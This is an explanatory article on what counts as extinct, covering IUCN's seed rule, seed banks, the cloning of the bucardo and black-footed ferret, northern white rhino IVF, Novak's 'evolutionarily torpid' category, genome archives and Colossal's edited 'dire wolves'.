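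The requirement for a protocol makes a species' status depend on what people know. Suppose a seed bank holds healthy seeds of a vanished orchid, but nobody can raise them to flowering. The rule does not cover the orchid, so it is Extinct by default, although its seeds are alive. If a botanist later works out how to raise the same seeds to flowering, the orchid can become Extinct in the Wild.

Finally, there must be potential for recovery in the original habitat. Read literally, the rule requires that a return be possible, but not that there be a plan or a budget for it. If a reservoir has permanently flooded the only valley where a plant grew, the plant's seeds may be in perfect condition and still fail the test.

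Captive animals and garden plants do not have to meet any of these conditions. In the marsh vole example, the species is Extinct in the Wild rather than Extinct because the last old male is still alive in the zoo, although he has no mate and the species has no future. Stored seeds count only if they could lead to a living population again. The category therefore combines two readings of "preserving life", one based on whether captives are alive now and the other on whether a species could be restored from its seeds.

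The formal definition of Extinct in the Wild does not mention seeds. IUCN has not changed its categories and criteria since 2001, and the 2024 guidelines reprint the old definition, which lists only cultivation, captivity and naturalised populations. The seed rule is in the accompanying guidance, which *2023 Report of the Standards and Petitions Committee* (Akçakaya, 2024) describes as the work of a seven-member committee. IUCN expects revisions to this guidance to add detail without changing its substance. Akçakaya and colleagues give examples of changes to the guidance up to 2024 and do not mention withdrawing the seed rule.

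By putting the rule in its guidance, IUCN avoided formally changing its definitions, but the rule stretches the existing definition of Extinct in the Wild, since seeds in a freezer are hardly "in cultivation". When a species changes category, assessors have to record whether its situation has changed or there is some other reason, and a change in the guidelines counts as "nongenuine". If the eight plants move from Extinct to Extinct in the Wild because of the new rule, assessors should record the move as nongenuine, since the plants' situation has not changed.

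### Plants and fungi, but not animals

The rule applies only to plants and fungi. When an animal species survives only as frozen cells or embryos, these do not affect its Red List status, although some conservationists want such species classed as not extinct.

The distinction between whole young organisms and other cells doesn't fully explain the rule. It could justify including seeds and excluding skin cell lines, but a frozen animal embryo is also a whole young organism, and the rule excludes it. The rule also includes spores, although a fern or mushroom spore is typically a single cell with no embryo.

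A better justification is that seeds and spores can develop without a parent's body, while mammal embryos and cloned cells need surrogates, if necessary from another species. Yet parasitic plants also depend on the living body of another species, because they must grow on a host. This makes them difficult to grow in a garden, which Dalrymple and Abeli give as a reason to keep them as seeds. The host, however, feeds the parasite without becoming part of it, whereas an egg donor passes its own mitochondria to the clone.

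Some animals also have stages that can be stored much like seeds. Brine shrimp and their relatives the fairy shrimps produce dormant embryos in tough shells, which can survive years of drying and hatch when wet. If a pond species of fairy shrimp died out while a laboratory kept a jar of its eggs, the eggs could be viable, well stored, easy to hatch and ready to return to a pond. They would then meet every condition of the rule except that they come from an animal.

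The distinction between plants and animals is therefore a convenient approximation. It correctly excludes a mammal that exists only as skin cells, but the other conditions would exclude it too, because for most mammals nobody has a protocol for turning frozen skin cells into a reproducing population. The distinction is hard to defend where it alone changes the outcome, as with the fairy shrimp. If IUCN deleted the words "plant or fungal", few frozen animals would qualify, and each new case would depend on whether the method works.

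The table shows how the rule changed the status of species whose last members, or last stored material, are in different places.

| What survives | Before August 2019 | Under the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Live seeds in the soil of the original habitat | not extinct | not extinct |
| Plants in a botanic garden | Extinct in the Wild | Extinct in the Wild |
| One old male in a zoo | Extinct in the Wild | Extinct in the Wild |
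| Seeds in a good seed bank, with a proven way to restore the species | Extinct | Extinct in the Wild |
| Seeds in the same bank that nobody can raise | Extinct | Extinct |
| Frozen animal cells or embryos | Extinct | Extinct |

### What has happened to species lost from the wild

Only 72 species were Extinct in the Wild in 2023, 33 of them animals and 39 plants. This count excludes listed species that were probably still living in the wild or whose names turned out to be duplicates. A species' prospects depend on how many individuals founded its collection, how large the collection has stayed and how long the species has lived there. The usual advice is to start with at least 30 to 50 founders, but some collections started with far fewer.

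Collections also lose species. Fant (2016), in *What to do when we can't bank on seeds*, cites figures for 844 plants that botanists identified in 2010 as extinct in the wild. The botanists used the phrase more loosely than IUCN does, because most of these plants were not in cultivation either. Collections held 9% of the plants (about 76) and had lost another 5% (about 42), so more than a third of the plants that had reached a collection had since disappeared from it. The causes are not recorded, but Fant thinks it likely that at least some of the collections had become too small or too inbred to survive.

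Having many collections is not enough to preserve a species' genetic diversity if they are managed separately. Fant's example is *Brighamia insignis*, a Hawaiian succulent with one known plant left in the wild. At least 57 botanical collections grow it, but they had no common plan for managing it. If most of their plants came from the same few parents, the collections would preserve much less diversity than one would expect from 57 of them. The Red List category would not show this, because the list measures extinction risk and was not designed to measure the loss of genetic diversity.

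Some plants have returned to the wild from stored seeds. *Diplotaxis siettiana*, a wild relative of rocket, was declared extinct in 1998, but a college in Madrid had already collected and stored its seeds. Conservationists used them to reintroduce the species, which is now critically endangered. This is a clear improvement on the Red List's scale because the plant is living in the wild again.

The grass *Bromus bromoideus* has only partly recovered. Botanists declared it extinct around 1930 and largely forgot about it until seeds turned up by chance in a collection. Several populations grown from those seeds are now in cultivation, and the species is listed as Extinct in the Wild. Its recovery depended on luck as well as storage, because nobody had been keeping the seeds to bring it back.

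Botanic gardens and seed banks have helped restore at least eight plant species or populations that had disappeared from their native ranges. Because this count includes only successes, it shows that restoration is possible but not how often it works. Abeli concluded in *Ex situ collections and their potential for the restoration of extinct plants* that restoration does not always succeed and that recovering lost genetic diversity from collections alone is very difficult. He also warned against using the possibility of recovery as an excuse for poor protection of plants in their natural habitats.

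## Frozen animal cells: the bucardo, the black-footed ferret and the northern white rhinoceros

The Red List's rule on stored seeds does not cover frozen animal cells, which need far more help than seeds to become living organisms. How much these cells can do for a species depends a good deal on which animals are still alive when someone thaws the cells.

The bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, had no living members when a laboratory cloned it in 2003. The black-footed ferret, a predator of the North American prairies, had a living population that breeders had raised from a handful of animals. The northern white rhinoceros has two living females, and neither can carry a calf. (Strictly, the bucardo and the northern white rhino are subspecies, and both have close relatives that are doing better.)

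### Cloning the bucardo

In 1999 researchers in Spain took skin samples from the last living bucardo, an old female, and froze cells from them. She died the next year. Folch and colleagues (2009), in *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies*, describe how they tried to clone her by nuclear transfer, which means putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg:

1. They gave domestic goats hormones to make them release many eggs at once, and collected the ripe eggs.
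2. They removed the nucleus from each egg.
3. They thawed the bucardo's skin cells and used electricity to fuse one with each emptied egg. This produced a single cell with a bucardo's nucleus inside a goat's egg.
4. They grew the resulting embryos in culture, some for 36 hours and others for seven days.
5. They transferred embryos to surrogate mothers whose reproductive cycles they had synchronised. The surrogates were Spanish ibex, the species the bucardo belonged to, or crosses between ibex and domestic goats.
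6. They monitored the pregnancies by measuring a protein in the surrogates' blood, and delivered one kid by caesarean section.

After the third step, the egg has to reset the nucleus, which was set up to run a skin cell, so that it can direct the growth of a whole animal. If the reset is incomplete, the embryo may stop dividing or develop badly.

Over two experiments, Folch and colleagues made at least 439 embryos and transferred 208 of them.

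| | Embryos of 3 to 6 cells, placed in the oviduct | Seven-day embryos, placed in the uterus |
|---|---|---|
| Embryos transferred | 184 | 24 |
| Surrogates | 49 | 8 |
| Pregnancies | 7 | 0 |
| Live births | 1 | 0 |

In the first experiment the team kept 255 embryos for the full seven days and transferred only 24, presumably because few of the others had developed that far. Early transfer seems better in the table, but the evidence is weak. If older embryos also had a one-in-seven chance of producing a pregnancy in each surrogate, there would still be about a 29% chance that none of the eight surrogates became pregnant.

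The female kid looked normal, and her nuclear DNA matched that of the frozen cells, but she died within minutes because her lungs were defective. José Folch said in an interview that only 1% to 4% of cloning attempts produce an animal that lives to adulthood (Marcos, 2009, *La clonación para multiplicar animales desaparecidos es el último recurso*). If each transferred embryo counts as an attempt, the bucardo project's 208 embryos would have produced between two and eight adults at that rate, but they produced none.

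Using another species' eggs and surrogates does not always end this way. *Production of Cloned Bighorn Sheep Embryos Using ISCNT via HMC* describes an experiment on the mouflon, a wild sheep. The researchers took cells from two dead females and used domestic sheep for the eggs and surrogates. One surrogate gave birth to an apparently normal mouflon.

Folch told Choi (2009), in *First Extinct-Animal Clone Created*, that his team planned to try cloning the bucardo again within a year or two. The team had resumed work by 2014. The kid that died in 2003 was still the only bucardo birth in Turner and colleagues' 2025 list of past and current de-extinction projects.

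### The black-footed ferret

Black-footed ferrets eat prairie dogs and live in their burrows. Farming and disease destroyed so much of this food and shelter that biologists presumed the ferret extinct, until a ranch dog near Meeteetse, Wyoming, brought one home in 1981. Conservationists later took 18 ferrets into captivity, but only seven bred, according to Ryan Phelan, a co-founder of Revive & Restore, in WKNO's *Clones of endangered ferrets offer path to recovery, scientists say* (2026). Every ferret alive before the cloning project therefore descended from those seven, and they are now all roughly cousins or siblings.

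Breeders used frozen sperm long before anyone cloned a ferret. *A Road Map for 21st Century Genetic Restoration* reports about 140 births by artificial insemination, eight of them from sperm that had been frozen for 10 to 20 years. This let males father kits after they had died. The method cannot let dead females reproduce, and it works only if somebody collected sperm while the male was alive. *Evolving conservation* reports that the gain in genetic diversity was about 0.2%, even with a male whose genes were scarce in the population.

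One of the 18 captured ferrets was a female named Willa, who died in 1988 and has no living descendants except through cloning. Scientists had sent some of her cells to San Diego, where they stayed frozen for more than thirty years. Cloning those cells produced Elizabeth Ann in 2020, then Noreen and Antonia in 2023. Domestic ferrets supplied the eggs and served as surrogate mothers.

Elizabeth Ann never reproduced. Antonia mated with a living male named Urchin and had three kits in 2024, of which a female, Sibert, and a male, Red Cloud, survived, New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Baby black-footed ferrets born to cloned mom offer hope for species* (2024). Four more litters followed in the summer of 2025, with six female and six male kits. The parents included Antonia, Noreen, Sibert and Red Cloud, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins*. Elizabeth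 Ann and Noreen died in 2025, Fanpage.it reported in *Così la clonazione sta aiutando a salvare dall'estinzione il furetto*.

The black-footed ferret is the best evidence that frozen animal cells can help a species. Its cells had been stored about ten times as long as the bucardo's, and they produced healthy animals that bred. Freezing itself therefore cannot explain the bucardo's failure.

The amount of genetic variation the ferrets have regained is harder to establish. Phelan says that Willa had three times more genetic diversity than the ferrets descended from the original seven, but only some of that diversity has reached the living population so far. A clone passes half of her genes to each kit, so if Willa had one copy of an unusual gene, there is a 75% chance that at least one of Antonia's first two surviving kits inherited it. Kits born to Sibert or Red Cloud carry about a quarter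 of Willa's genes. More litters from Antonia would pass on a larger share of Willa's genes, but those genes will spread only if breeders keep pairing Antonia's descendants with other ferrets.

Antonia could not have had kits without Urchin or another living male, however well the frozen cells had kept. People also knew how to house, feed and breed the species because they had kept a captive population. Every clone inherits the domestic ferret's mitochondria from the egg, but this is less of a problem here than it would be for an extinct species. Only females pass on their mitochondria, so Sibert's young will inherit them and Red Cloud's will not. Breeders who want Willa's genes without the foreign mitochondria can breed from her clones' sons.

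Cloning ferrets does not improve their prairie habitat. Perhaps a few hundred live in the wild, where plague still kills them and a long drought has reduced the prairie dogs they depend on. *Black-footed ferrets aren't thriving anywhere* (Koshmrl, October 2026) described Wyoming's Shirley Basin, where conservationists first released captive-bred ferrets, as a rare place where the animals were doing fairly well and spreading. Willa's genes may help future ferrets resist disease or avoid the effects of inbreeding, but nobody has tested this in the wild. In May 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service had no immediate plans to release the clones or their offspring, according to La Nación's *Una hurona de patas negras murió en 1988*. Phelan expects later descendants to be released.

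### What the Frozen Zoo holds

Willa's cells were in the Frozen Zoo, which the pathologist Kurt Benirschke began at the San Diego Zoo in 1975. The collection keeps living cell lines, sperm and eggs, and is one of six in the zoo's biodiversity bank. By Novak's count, it had cell lines from more than 1,000 species in 2018, and the number of species has since passed 1,300.

Benirschke had no way of turning most of these cells into animals. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* quotes him as saying in 1984 that he kept cell lines for a time "when animals of this nature will no longer be available". At the time, laboratories could produce animals only from sperm and eggs or from embryonic and fetal cells, while most wildlife samples came from adult animals, often dead ones. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that an adult cell could also be used to produce an animal. Cloning did not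 produce a result that conservationists could use until the 2020s.

The Frozen Zoo stores only animal cells, so it can't back up the plants that have lost their wild populations. Of the 72 species that were Extinct in the Wild in 2023, 39 were plants and 33 were animals, so the collection could cover at most 46% of the category. The actual share depends on how many of the 33 animals are in the collection, which can't be determined from its total of 1,300 species.

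The total is also a poor guide to how much could be restored. Each species counts once, whether its cells come from one animal or fifty. The total includes species with no relatives that could serve as surrogates, as well as birds and reptiles, for which cloning may not work at all.

### The northern white rhinoceros

The last two northern white rhinos are Najin and her daughter Fatu, who live at the Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya. They came from a Czech zoo in 2009 with two males, Suni and Sudan, because zoologists hoped an African setting would encourage them to breed. The animals mated, but neither female became pregnant. Suni died in 2014 and Sudan in 2018, as Ekolist.cz reports in *Vědci vytvořili další embryo ohrožených nosorožců, mají dvě náhradní matky*.

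The BioRescue consortium, led by a Berlin wildlife institute, has been trying since 2019 to produce calves by in vitro fertilisation. Its veterinarians collect eggs from Fatu, and a laboratory in Italy fertilises them with frozen sperm from dead males and freezes the embryos. By August 2025 the team had collected eggs from Fatu 21 times and made 38 embryos, according to Safari Park Dvůr Králové's *BioRescue scientists produced three new embryos* (2025). One more followed in early 2026.

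Because Najin and Fatu cannot carry a pregnancy, southern white rhinos have to carry the embryos. The team first practised with southern white embryos and needed 13 attempts to achieve a sustained pregnancy, according to Air & Space Magazine's *World's First IVF Rhino Pregnancy Could Save a Nearly Extinct Subspecies*. The surrogate, Curra, died of an infection linked to flooding before giving birth. Genetic tests confirmed that her male fetus had come from the transferred embryo, according to the Max Delbrück Center's *The first successful transfer of a rhino embryo*.

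Transfers of northern white embryos began in July 2024. Two more followed by May 2025 and another three in the second half of that year, but none led to a lasting pregnancy. After the December 2024 transfer, the surrogate's uterus showed possible signs of pregnancy, but tests found no northern white DNA. Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) announced in April that two more southern white females, both of which had already had calves, had joined the programme as possible surrogates. In late September 2026, BioRescue's website still described Najin and Fatu as the last two northern white rhinos, and the April announcement was still its latest news.

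Six failures are weak evidence against the method. If each transfer has a one in 13 chance of success, as the earlier trials loosely suggest, six in a row will fail about 62% of the time. BioRescue points out that human in vitro fertilisation took more than 100 attempts, but doctors could collect eggs from many women, while BioRescue has one donor. It has used at least six of its 39 embryos, leaving at most 33. If it transferred those 33 one at a time, with the same chance of success, it would have a 93% chance of at least one pregnancy but would average only two or three. That is far too few for a herd, and some pregnancies would probably fail.

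The calves will also need company, and BioRescue's scientists hope they will be born while Najin and Fatu are alive, so that they can grow up with their own subspecies. If both females die first, only southern white rhinos will be left to raise them. Frozen cells do not preserve the habits of adult northern white rhinos, but the two subspecies are similar, so it is uncertain what the calves would miss.

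### Making eggs and sperm from stem cells

Fatu is the last fertile donor, which also makes her a bottleneck. Novak counted frozen cells from about a dozen northern white genetic lines, but most of those animals cannot contribute through Fatu's eggs. Researchers in Osaka and Berlin are trying to make eggs from ordinary body cells so that those animals' genes can be used.

The laboratory first returns a skin cell to a state like that of an early embryo by switching on a small set of genes. The resulting stem cells can multiply almost without limit and can, in principle, become any tissue. The laboratory then exposes them to the signals that make such cells develop into sperm or eggs in the body. Finally, it fertilises an egg, grows an embryo and transfers it to a surrogate.

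Turner and colleagues explain why making eggs and sperm from stored cells would be better than cloning for a species with many stored cell lines. A clone has the same combination of genes as its donor. When a cell makes an egg or sperm, it shuffles its two sets of chromosomes and passes on one mixed set, so each offspring is genetically new. Laboratories have done the whole procedure in model species such as mice. For the northern white rhino, they have so far made only precursors, which still have to mature into working eggs and sperm.

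A related plan avoids some of the laboratory work by using a living male. Researchers would turn stem cells into sperm-producing cells and transplant them into the testes of a southern white rhino, which would then make northern white sperm. This could add new fathers, but BioRescue already has frozen sperm, and its main problem is a lack of eggs.

The table compares what living animals have to provide under each method.

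| What is needed | Cloning | Fertilising a collected egg | Eggs and sperm from stem cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | a living donor, often of another species | a living female of the same species | no living donor, if the method works |
| Sperm | not needed | can come from a freezer | no living donor, if the method works |
| Pregnancy | a surrogate | a surrogate, if the egg donor cannot carry | a surrogate |
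| Upbringing | adults of the same or a similar species | the same | the same |
| Natural breeding afterwards | a mate | a mate | a mate |

Stem cells could remove the need for an egg donor, but a surrogate would still have to carry each calf. A rhino pregnancy lasts well over a year, so the number of calves depends heavily on how many healthy southern white females are available.

### Can one female found a population?

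Whatever the method, a restored population can have no more genetic variation than the frozen cells. This limit is severe for the bucardo, as a short calculation shows.

Biologists often measure variation as the chance that two copies of a gene, picked at random from a population, differ. Suppose N unrelated founders contribute equally to a new population. Together they carry 2N copies of each gene, so two copies picked at random from their descendants have a 1/(2N) chance of descending from the same founding copy, in which case they cannot differ. The new population therefore starts with a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of the original variation.

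Rare forms of a gene are at greater risk, as they are when a genebank regrows seed from too few plants. With N animals, the chance of losing a form present in 5% of copies is 0.95 to the power of 2N.

| Founders | Variation kept at the start | Chance of losing a form present in 5% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bucardo) | 50% | 90% |
| 7 (ferrets that bred) | 93% | 49% |
| 8 (with Willa) | 94% | 44% |
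| 12 (rhino lines in freezers) | 96% | 29% |
| 30 (a usual minimum) | 98% | 5% |

These figures are optimistic for real populations. The captured ferrets came from one remnant colony, were probably related, and did not contribute equally to later generations. A population also keeps losing variation in every generation while it is small. Willa is therefore more valuable to the ferrets than the increase from seven founders to eight suggests, because her cells can replace variation lost over decades of captive breeding.

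All 39 rhino embryos have Fatu as their mother, which limits their genetic variation. If two copies of a gene are picked at random from the embryos, both come from Fatu a quarter of the time, and half of those pairs descend from the same one of her two copies. However many males supplied the sperm, the embryos can't keep more than 87.5% of the original variation, which is what four equal founders would keep. BioRescue therefore needs eggs from other cell lines to establish a population rather than just produce a few calves.

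The first difficulty with the bucardo, more basic than variation, is that every clone of a female is female. To breed, the clones would need males from another kind of Spanish ibex, and their kids would be half bucardo. Breeders could raise the share by mating the sons in each generation with more clones, to 75%, then 87.5%, and about 97% by the fifth generation. Every male would still have a Y chromosome from the other ibex, because sons get theirs from their fathers. If goats had supplied the eggs for cloning, all the animals would also have goat mitochondria.

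Repeated mating to the clones would also make the herd very inbred. If the last bucardo had two different forms of a gene, only about half of her nearly pure descendants would have both. García-González and Margalida (2014), in *The Arguments against Cloning the Pyrenean Wild Goat*, describe her as old, infertile and "highly homozygous", meaning that her two copies of most genes were already the same. She may also have had a hereditary heart disease, which her clones would share. The expected inbreeding supports their view that her cells were unlikely to found a viable wild population.

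García-González and Margalida proposed instead to encourage a herd of more than 100 ibex of another subspecies, which already lived 20 km from the last bucardo's home and was spreading. This would cost less and would put breeding goats in the mountains, but it would not restore the bucardo, which was larger and had some distinctive skeletal features. They suggest that the living ibex are probably at least as close genetically to the bucardo as animals produced by cloning and genetic engineering would be. This is plausible for heavily altered animals, but not for a clone, whose nuclear DNA is the bucardo's own.

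A laboratory might one day produce a male by adding a Y chromosome from a related ibex to the last female's frozen cells. The resulting animal would be genetically edited, and the change would not add variation to the thousands of other genes for which she had none.

### Novak's "evolutionarily torpid" species

Novak's 2018 article makes the most developed case that a species can survive as frozen cells. He argues that a fertilised egg is an individual animal at the single-celled stage through which every animal passes. Laboratories have frozen fertilised mammal eggs and produced young from them years later. If every grown animal of a species died while some of its fertilised eggs remained frozen, surrogates might still bring the species back, so Novak sees no reason to call it extinct. Because cloning and stem-cell methods can now turn other cells into animals, he concludes that those cells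 should count as individuals too.

He proposes a scale with several grades. A species that has stopped reproducing is "functionally extinct" if nobody has usable reproductive material from it, and "evolutionarily torpid" if somebody does. It becomes globally extinct only when the last animal is dead and no reproductive material of any kind remains. On this scale, the bucardo and the northern white rhino belong in the same grade, although no bucardos are alive and two northern white rhinos are.

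Novak concedes that a torpid species no longer evolves, but he holds that an animal grown from its cells would belong to the original species rather than be a proxy for it.

Novak has good answers to two objections to that claim. Some biologists say a clone is not the real thing because it develops and grows up in unusual conditions, which affect how its genes work. Novak replies that the same is true of California condors and black-footed ferrets raised in captivity, and few conservationists would call those proxies. Others object that the clone's mitochondria come from another species. He points out that the brown bears on three Alaskan islands all have polar bear mitochondria from ancient interbreeding, and biologists still classify them as brown bears. The comparison is reasonable because goats and Spanish ibex can interbreed too, as Folch's hybrid surrogates show.

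These replies support the view that a healthy clone of the last bucardo would have been a bucardo, but not that her skin cells are bucardos now. The argument works best for fertilised eggs, which are an early stage in an animal's life, whereas a skin cell is part of an animal that has already developed. A new individual begins when somebody puts the skin cell's nucleus into an egg, which supplies nearly everything else in the new cell, including the machinery that resets the nucleus.

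Needing a womb doesn't disqualify a frozen embryo from being an individual, because every mammal embryo needs one. The surrogate's species affects the chance of a successful pregnancy, but it doesn't change what the embryo is. There is therefore a fair case that a northern white rhino embryo in an Italian freezer is an individual rhino, at least on the view that frozen embryos are alive. The case is much weaker for a bucardo skin cell, which lacks an egg.

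Novak could give up the claim about individuals and keep his category by saying that a torpid species has no living members, or too few to breed, but that people could still restore it. He cites the philosophers Siipi and Finkelman, who call a species that people could recover "non-extinct". He would then not have to count cells as members, but whether a species is torpid would depend on what counts as recovery. Novak calls the 2003 cloning the first recovery of a torpid species. By his own definition, though, a species is torpid because it has stopped reproducing, and the cloned kid, which lived for seven minutes, did not restart reproduction.

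The same problem arises with the gastric-brooding frog, an Australian species that died out in the 1980s. Researchers made embryos by cloning tissue that had been in an ordinary freezer for more than thirty years, but the embryos never became frogs, let alone a population. Novak calls this a partial success, while Turner and colleagues write as if cloning had already brought the frog back.

A stricter version of Novak's category would require enough cells, from enough males and females, to found a breeding population by methods that already work. The bucardo would fail this test because all its cells come from one female. The northern white rhino has a dozen cell lines but would fail for now because nobody has turned them into eggs. Embryos made from Fatu's eggs would not change this yet, because none has led to a lasting pregnancy. Willa's cells have passed a different, easier test, since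 living ferrets supplied the males and most of the genes.

Novak asks whether the northern white rhino would be extinct between the death of the last adult and the birth of the first calf. On his account, it would still exist. In 2018 he thought a new generation was likely within a decade, possibly after both females had died. But if the remaining embryos fail and the stem-cell work never produces an egg, no calf will be born, even though the freezers will contain the same cells as before. Calling the species torpid in the meantime therefore means predicting that laboratories will be able to produce a calf.

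## Stored genome sequences and the dire wolf

If a species' living members and frozen cells are all gone, its genome sequence may still exist as a file. Novak's category of torpid species does not include such a species, because the category requires stored reproductive material. Researchers have synthesised whole genomes from such files for a few viruses and microbes. For an animal, the practical method is still to edit parts of the sequence into a living relative's cells. Colossal Biosciences did this with grey wolf cells and announced in April 2025 that it had brought back the dire wolf.

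### The Earth BioGenome Project

The most ambitious effort to make such files is the Earth BioGenome Project, an international network of sequencing programmes that began in 2018. It aims to sequence all of the roughly 1.7 million named species of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. These include all animals, plants and fungi, and many single-celled organisms. By the end of 2024, the network and other laboratories had released roughly 3,500 genomes that met the project's quality standard, about one for every 500 named species. Its next target is 150,000 species in four years, a little over 3,000 genomes a month.

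The network's members want the files for research, farming and conservation, mostly for uses that do not involve building an organism. A genome can help a zoo avoid pairing close relatives, or help investigators trace where smugglers caught an animal. One good genome per species would be a poor basis for restoring the species, but it is a sensible start for this other work because researchers can compare later samples with it.

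### What a sequence leaves out

A stored genome sequence may be missing some of its letters. Machines read DNA in pieces, and software joins the pieces where they overlap. If the same letters repeat over a stretch longer than a piece, the software can't determine how many repeats there are or how they fit together. Researchers announced a finished human genome in 2003, but about 8% of it stayed blank until 2022, when researchers filled the gaps using machines that read much longer pieces. The gaps included most of the centromeres, which a cell uses to pull its chromosomes apart when it divides.

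Longer reads do not help with fossils, because the DNA in old bone has broken up, often into pieces of fewer than a hundred letters. Researchers usually place each piece by finding its match in the genome of a living relative. A stretch that the relative lacks has no match, so it tends to be missing from the reconstructed genome. Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, conclude that nobody can reconstruct a complete genome from material this fragmentary.

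An ordinary sequence also omits the small chemical groups that cells attach to DNA, which help to control which genes are active. Some newer machines can detect these marks, so an archive could record them for the tissue in the sample. In around a hundred mammalian genes, the marks depend on which parent the gene came from, and only one parent's copy works. An embryo with the wrong set of marks usually dies. A cloned nucleus already carries its marks, but somebody would have to add them in the right places to newly synthesised DNA, which has none.

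An embryo also needs an egg, which contains the proteins and RNA (working copies of genes) that run the first cell divisions before the embryo's own genes take over. The genome includes the instructions for making these, but only the ovary of a living female carries them out. The egg also supplies the mitochondria, which have their own DNA. Sequencing projects often record this DNA too, since a cell has many copies of it, but if it wasn't recorded, it is lost once the tissue is gone.

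Mammals also need a womb, and many young animals need microbes from their mothers. A young koala eats a special form of its mother's droppings, which gives it gut bacteria that help it digest eucalyptus leaves. The koala's genome does not include the DNA of those bacteria, and researchers who assemble a genome normally discard bacterial DNA as contamination.

CNA's commentary *‘De-extinct’ dire wolves hide humanity’s destruction of nature* mocks the idea that a good genome is a "save game" point from which people can replay a species when conditions improve. The comparison is useful because a saved game loads only in a program that can read it, just as a mammal's genome needs at least an egg and a mother to produce an animal.

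### One genome and a whole population

A reference genome usually comes from one individual. If the file keeps that individual's two copies of each gene separate, animals built from it could have at most half of the species' original variation, the same limit as for the last bucardo. Many reference genomes preserve less of it, because the software merges the two copies into a single sequence. Every animal built from a merged file would have two identical copies of every gene, as would its descendants until new mutations arose.

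Building animals from a merged genome file would also be dangerous. Many harmful gene variants have no effect as long as an animal also has a normal copy of the gene. Suppose the sequenced animal carried 40 of these variants, each on only one of its two copies. A merged file would include about 20 of them, and animals built from it would have those 20 variants in both copies, with no normal copy to compensate.

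Davinack and Daniels stress that much of a species exists only at the population level. The frequency of each genetic variant differs from place to place, and past migrations and population crashes leave traces in that pattern. One genome shows very little of this, but they accept that researchers can recover far more where museums hold many well-preserved specimens. By the founder formula, the genomes of 50 unrelated animals would contain 99% of the original variation. The loss of variation therefore depends largely on how many individuals researchers sequence, and extra files cost little to store. The lack of eggs and wombs is a harder problem because more sequencing can't supply them.

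Davinack and Daniels think old genomes could do more for species that are still alive. Museum skins may contain genetic variants that a population lost when its numbers crashed, and breeders or gene editors could restore some of them. The living animals would supply everything that the stored sequences lack.

### Organisms started from synthesised DNA

A virus is the easiest thing to recreate from a stored genome sequence, because it is little more than genetic material in a protein coat and the cell it infects makes new copies of it. In 2003 the American geneticist Craig Venter and his colleagues synthesised the genome of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria, and the synthetic genome produced working phages.

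In 2010 Venter's institute did something similar with a bacterium. The team synthesised the genome of a *Mycoplasma* species from a sequence stored on a computer, with a few deliberate changes, and placed it in a cell of a closely related species. The cell began making the proteins that its new genome coded for. As it grew and divided, its descendants kept less and less of the old cell's material, and they behaved like the species whose genome had been synthesised.

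This is the best evidence that a sequence can serve as an archive. The researchers started with a file and ended with a self-reproducing organism of the recorded species. But they needed a living cell from a close relative, and no synthetic genome has yet produced a cell without being put into an existing one. The method would not work if all *Mycoplasma* died out, even if the stored sequence survived.

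Yeast is closer to animals than bacteria are because its cells keep their chromosomes in a nucleus. By early 2025 an international consortium had built synthetic versions of all sixteen yeast chromosomes, but most were in separate strains, and the consortium had not yet combined all sixteen in one cell. At that point the largest synthetic genome running a cell by itself was a redesigned genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, from 2019.

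| Synthesised DNA | Year | Letters | How many times longer the grey wolf's genome is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteriophage genome | 2003 | 5,386 | about 450,000 |
| *Mycoplasma* genome | 2010 | 1.1 million | about 2,200 |
| *E. coli* genome | 2019 | 4 million | about 600 |
| All yeast chromosomes, not yet in one cell | 2025 | 12 million | about 200 |

A grey wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, counting one copy of each chromosome, and the human genome has about 3 billion. Making a wolf from a stored sequence is harder than the number of letters suggests because a wolf, unlike a bacterium, also needs parental marks on its genes, an egg and a womb.

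In September 2025, researchers in California reported using an AI model trained on DNA sequences to write new genomes resembling that of the bacteriophage from 2003. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working phages. None of the 16 genomes had existed in nature, so a genome can work without being an accurate record of any ancestor. If AI were used to fill the gaps in an extinct animal's damaged sequence, it might supply letters that work, but that would not show whether the animal had the same ones.

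### How Colossal made its wolves

Dire wolves were large carnivores that lived in the Americas until about 13,000 years ago. They left no frozen cells, so Colossal Biosciences had to work from data. According to the company, its researchers recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone. The two animals lived about 59,000 years apart, so their DNA provides very little information about the variation within any one population.

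The researchers compared the ancient sequences with the genomes of living members of the dog family to look for variants that might explain the dire wolf's size, build and coat. They then made 20 edits in 14 genes in grey wolf cells. Michigan Public (2025) reported that 15 of the edits reproduced "exact extinct variants". The other five were changes already known to lighten the coats of living wolves or dogs. Colossal used these because it had found that the dire wolf's own pigment genes might cause deafness or blindness in a grey wolf. Any attempt to edit an extinct animal's variants into a living relative faces this problem, because a variant that was harmless in one genome can cause harm in another.

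Dire wolf DNA served only as a reference for the edits, as Discover Magazine's *Dire Wolf De-Extinction Breeds Both Hope and Uncertainty* points out. No DNA from the fossils went into the animals. This makes a statement by the company's chief executive, Ben Lamm, misleading. Refractor's *Is the dire wolf back from extinction* quotes him as saying that his team "took DNA from" the fossils and "made healthy dire wolf puppies".

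The team then cloned the edited cells by the same basic method as for the bucardo, with domestic dogs as surrogates. Two pups, Romulus and Remus, were born on 1 October 2024, and a third, Khaleesi, in January 2025. Colossal Biosciences presented them to the public on 7 April 2025. Its *Colossal Announces World's First De-Extinction* (2025) called the dire wolf "the world's first successfully de-extincted animal".

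The cells came from blood, which is easier to collect than skin. Colossal also used blood cells to clone four red wolves, a critically endangered American species. Even the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which rejected the company's main claim, acknowledged in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that isolating these cells was a significant breakthrough.

### How many differences remain

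Davinack and Daniels cite an estimate that dire wolves separated from the ancestors of living wolves and their close relatives about 5.7 million years ago. They found no evidence in the literature that dire wolves had recently interbred with grey wolves or coyotes. Dire wolves and grey wolves therefore had millions of years to accumulate differences.

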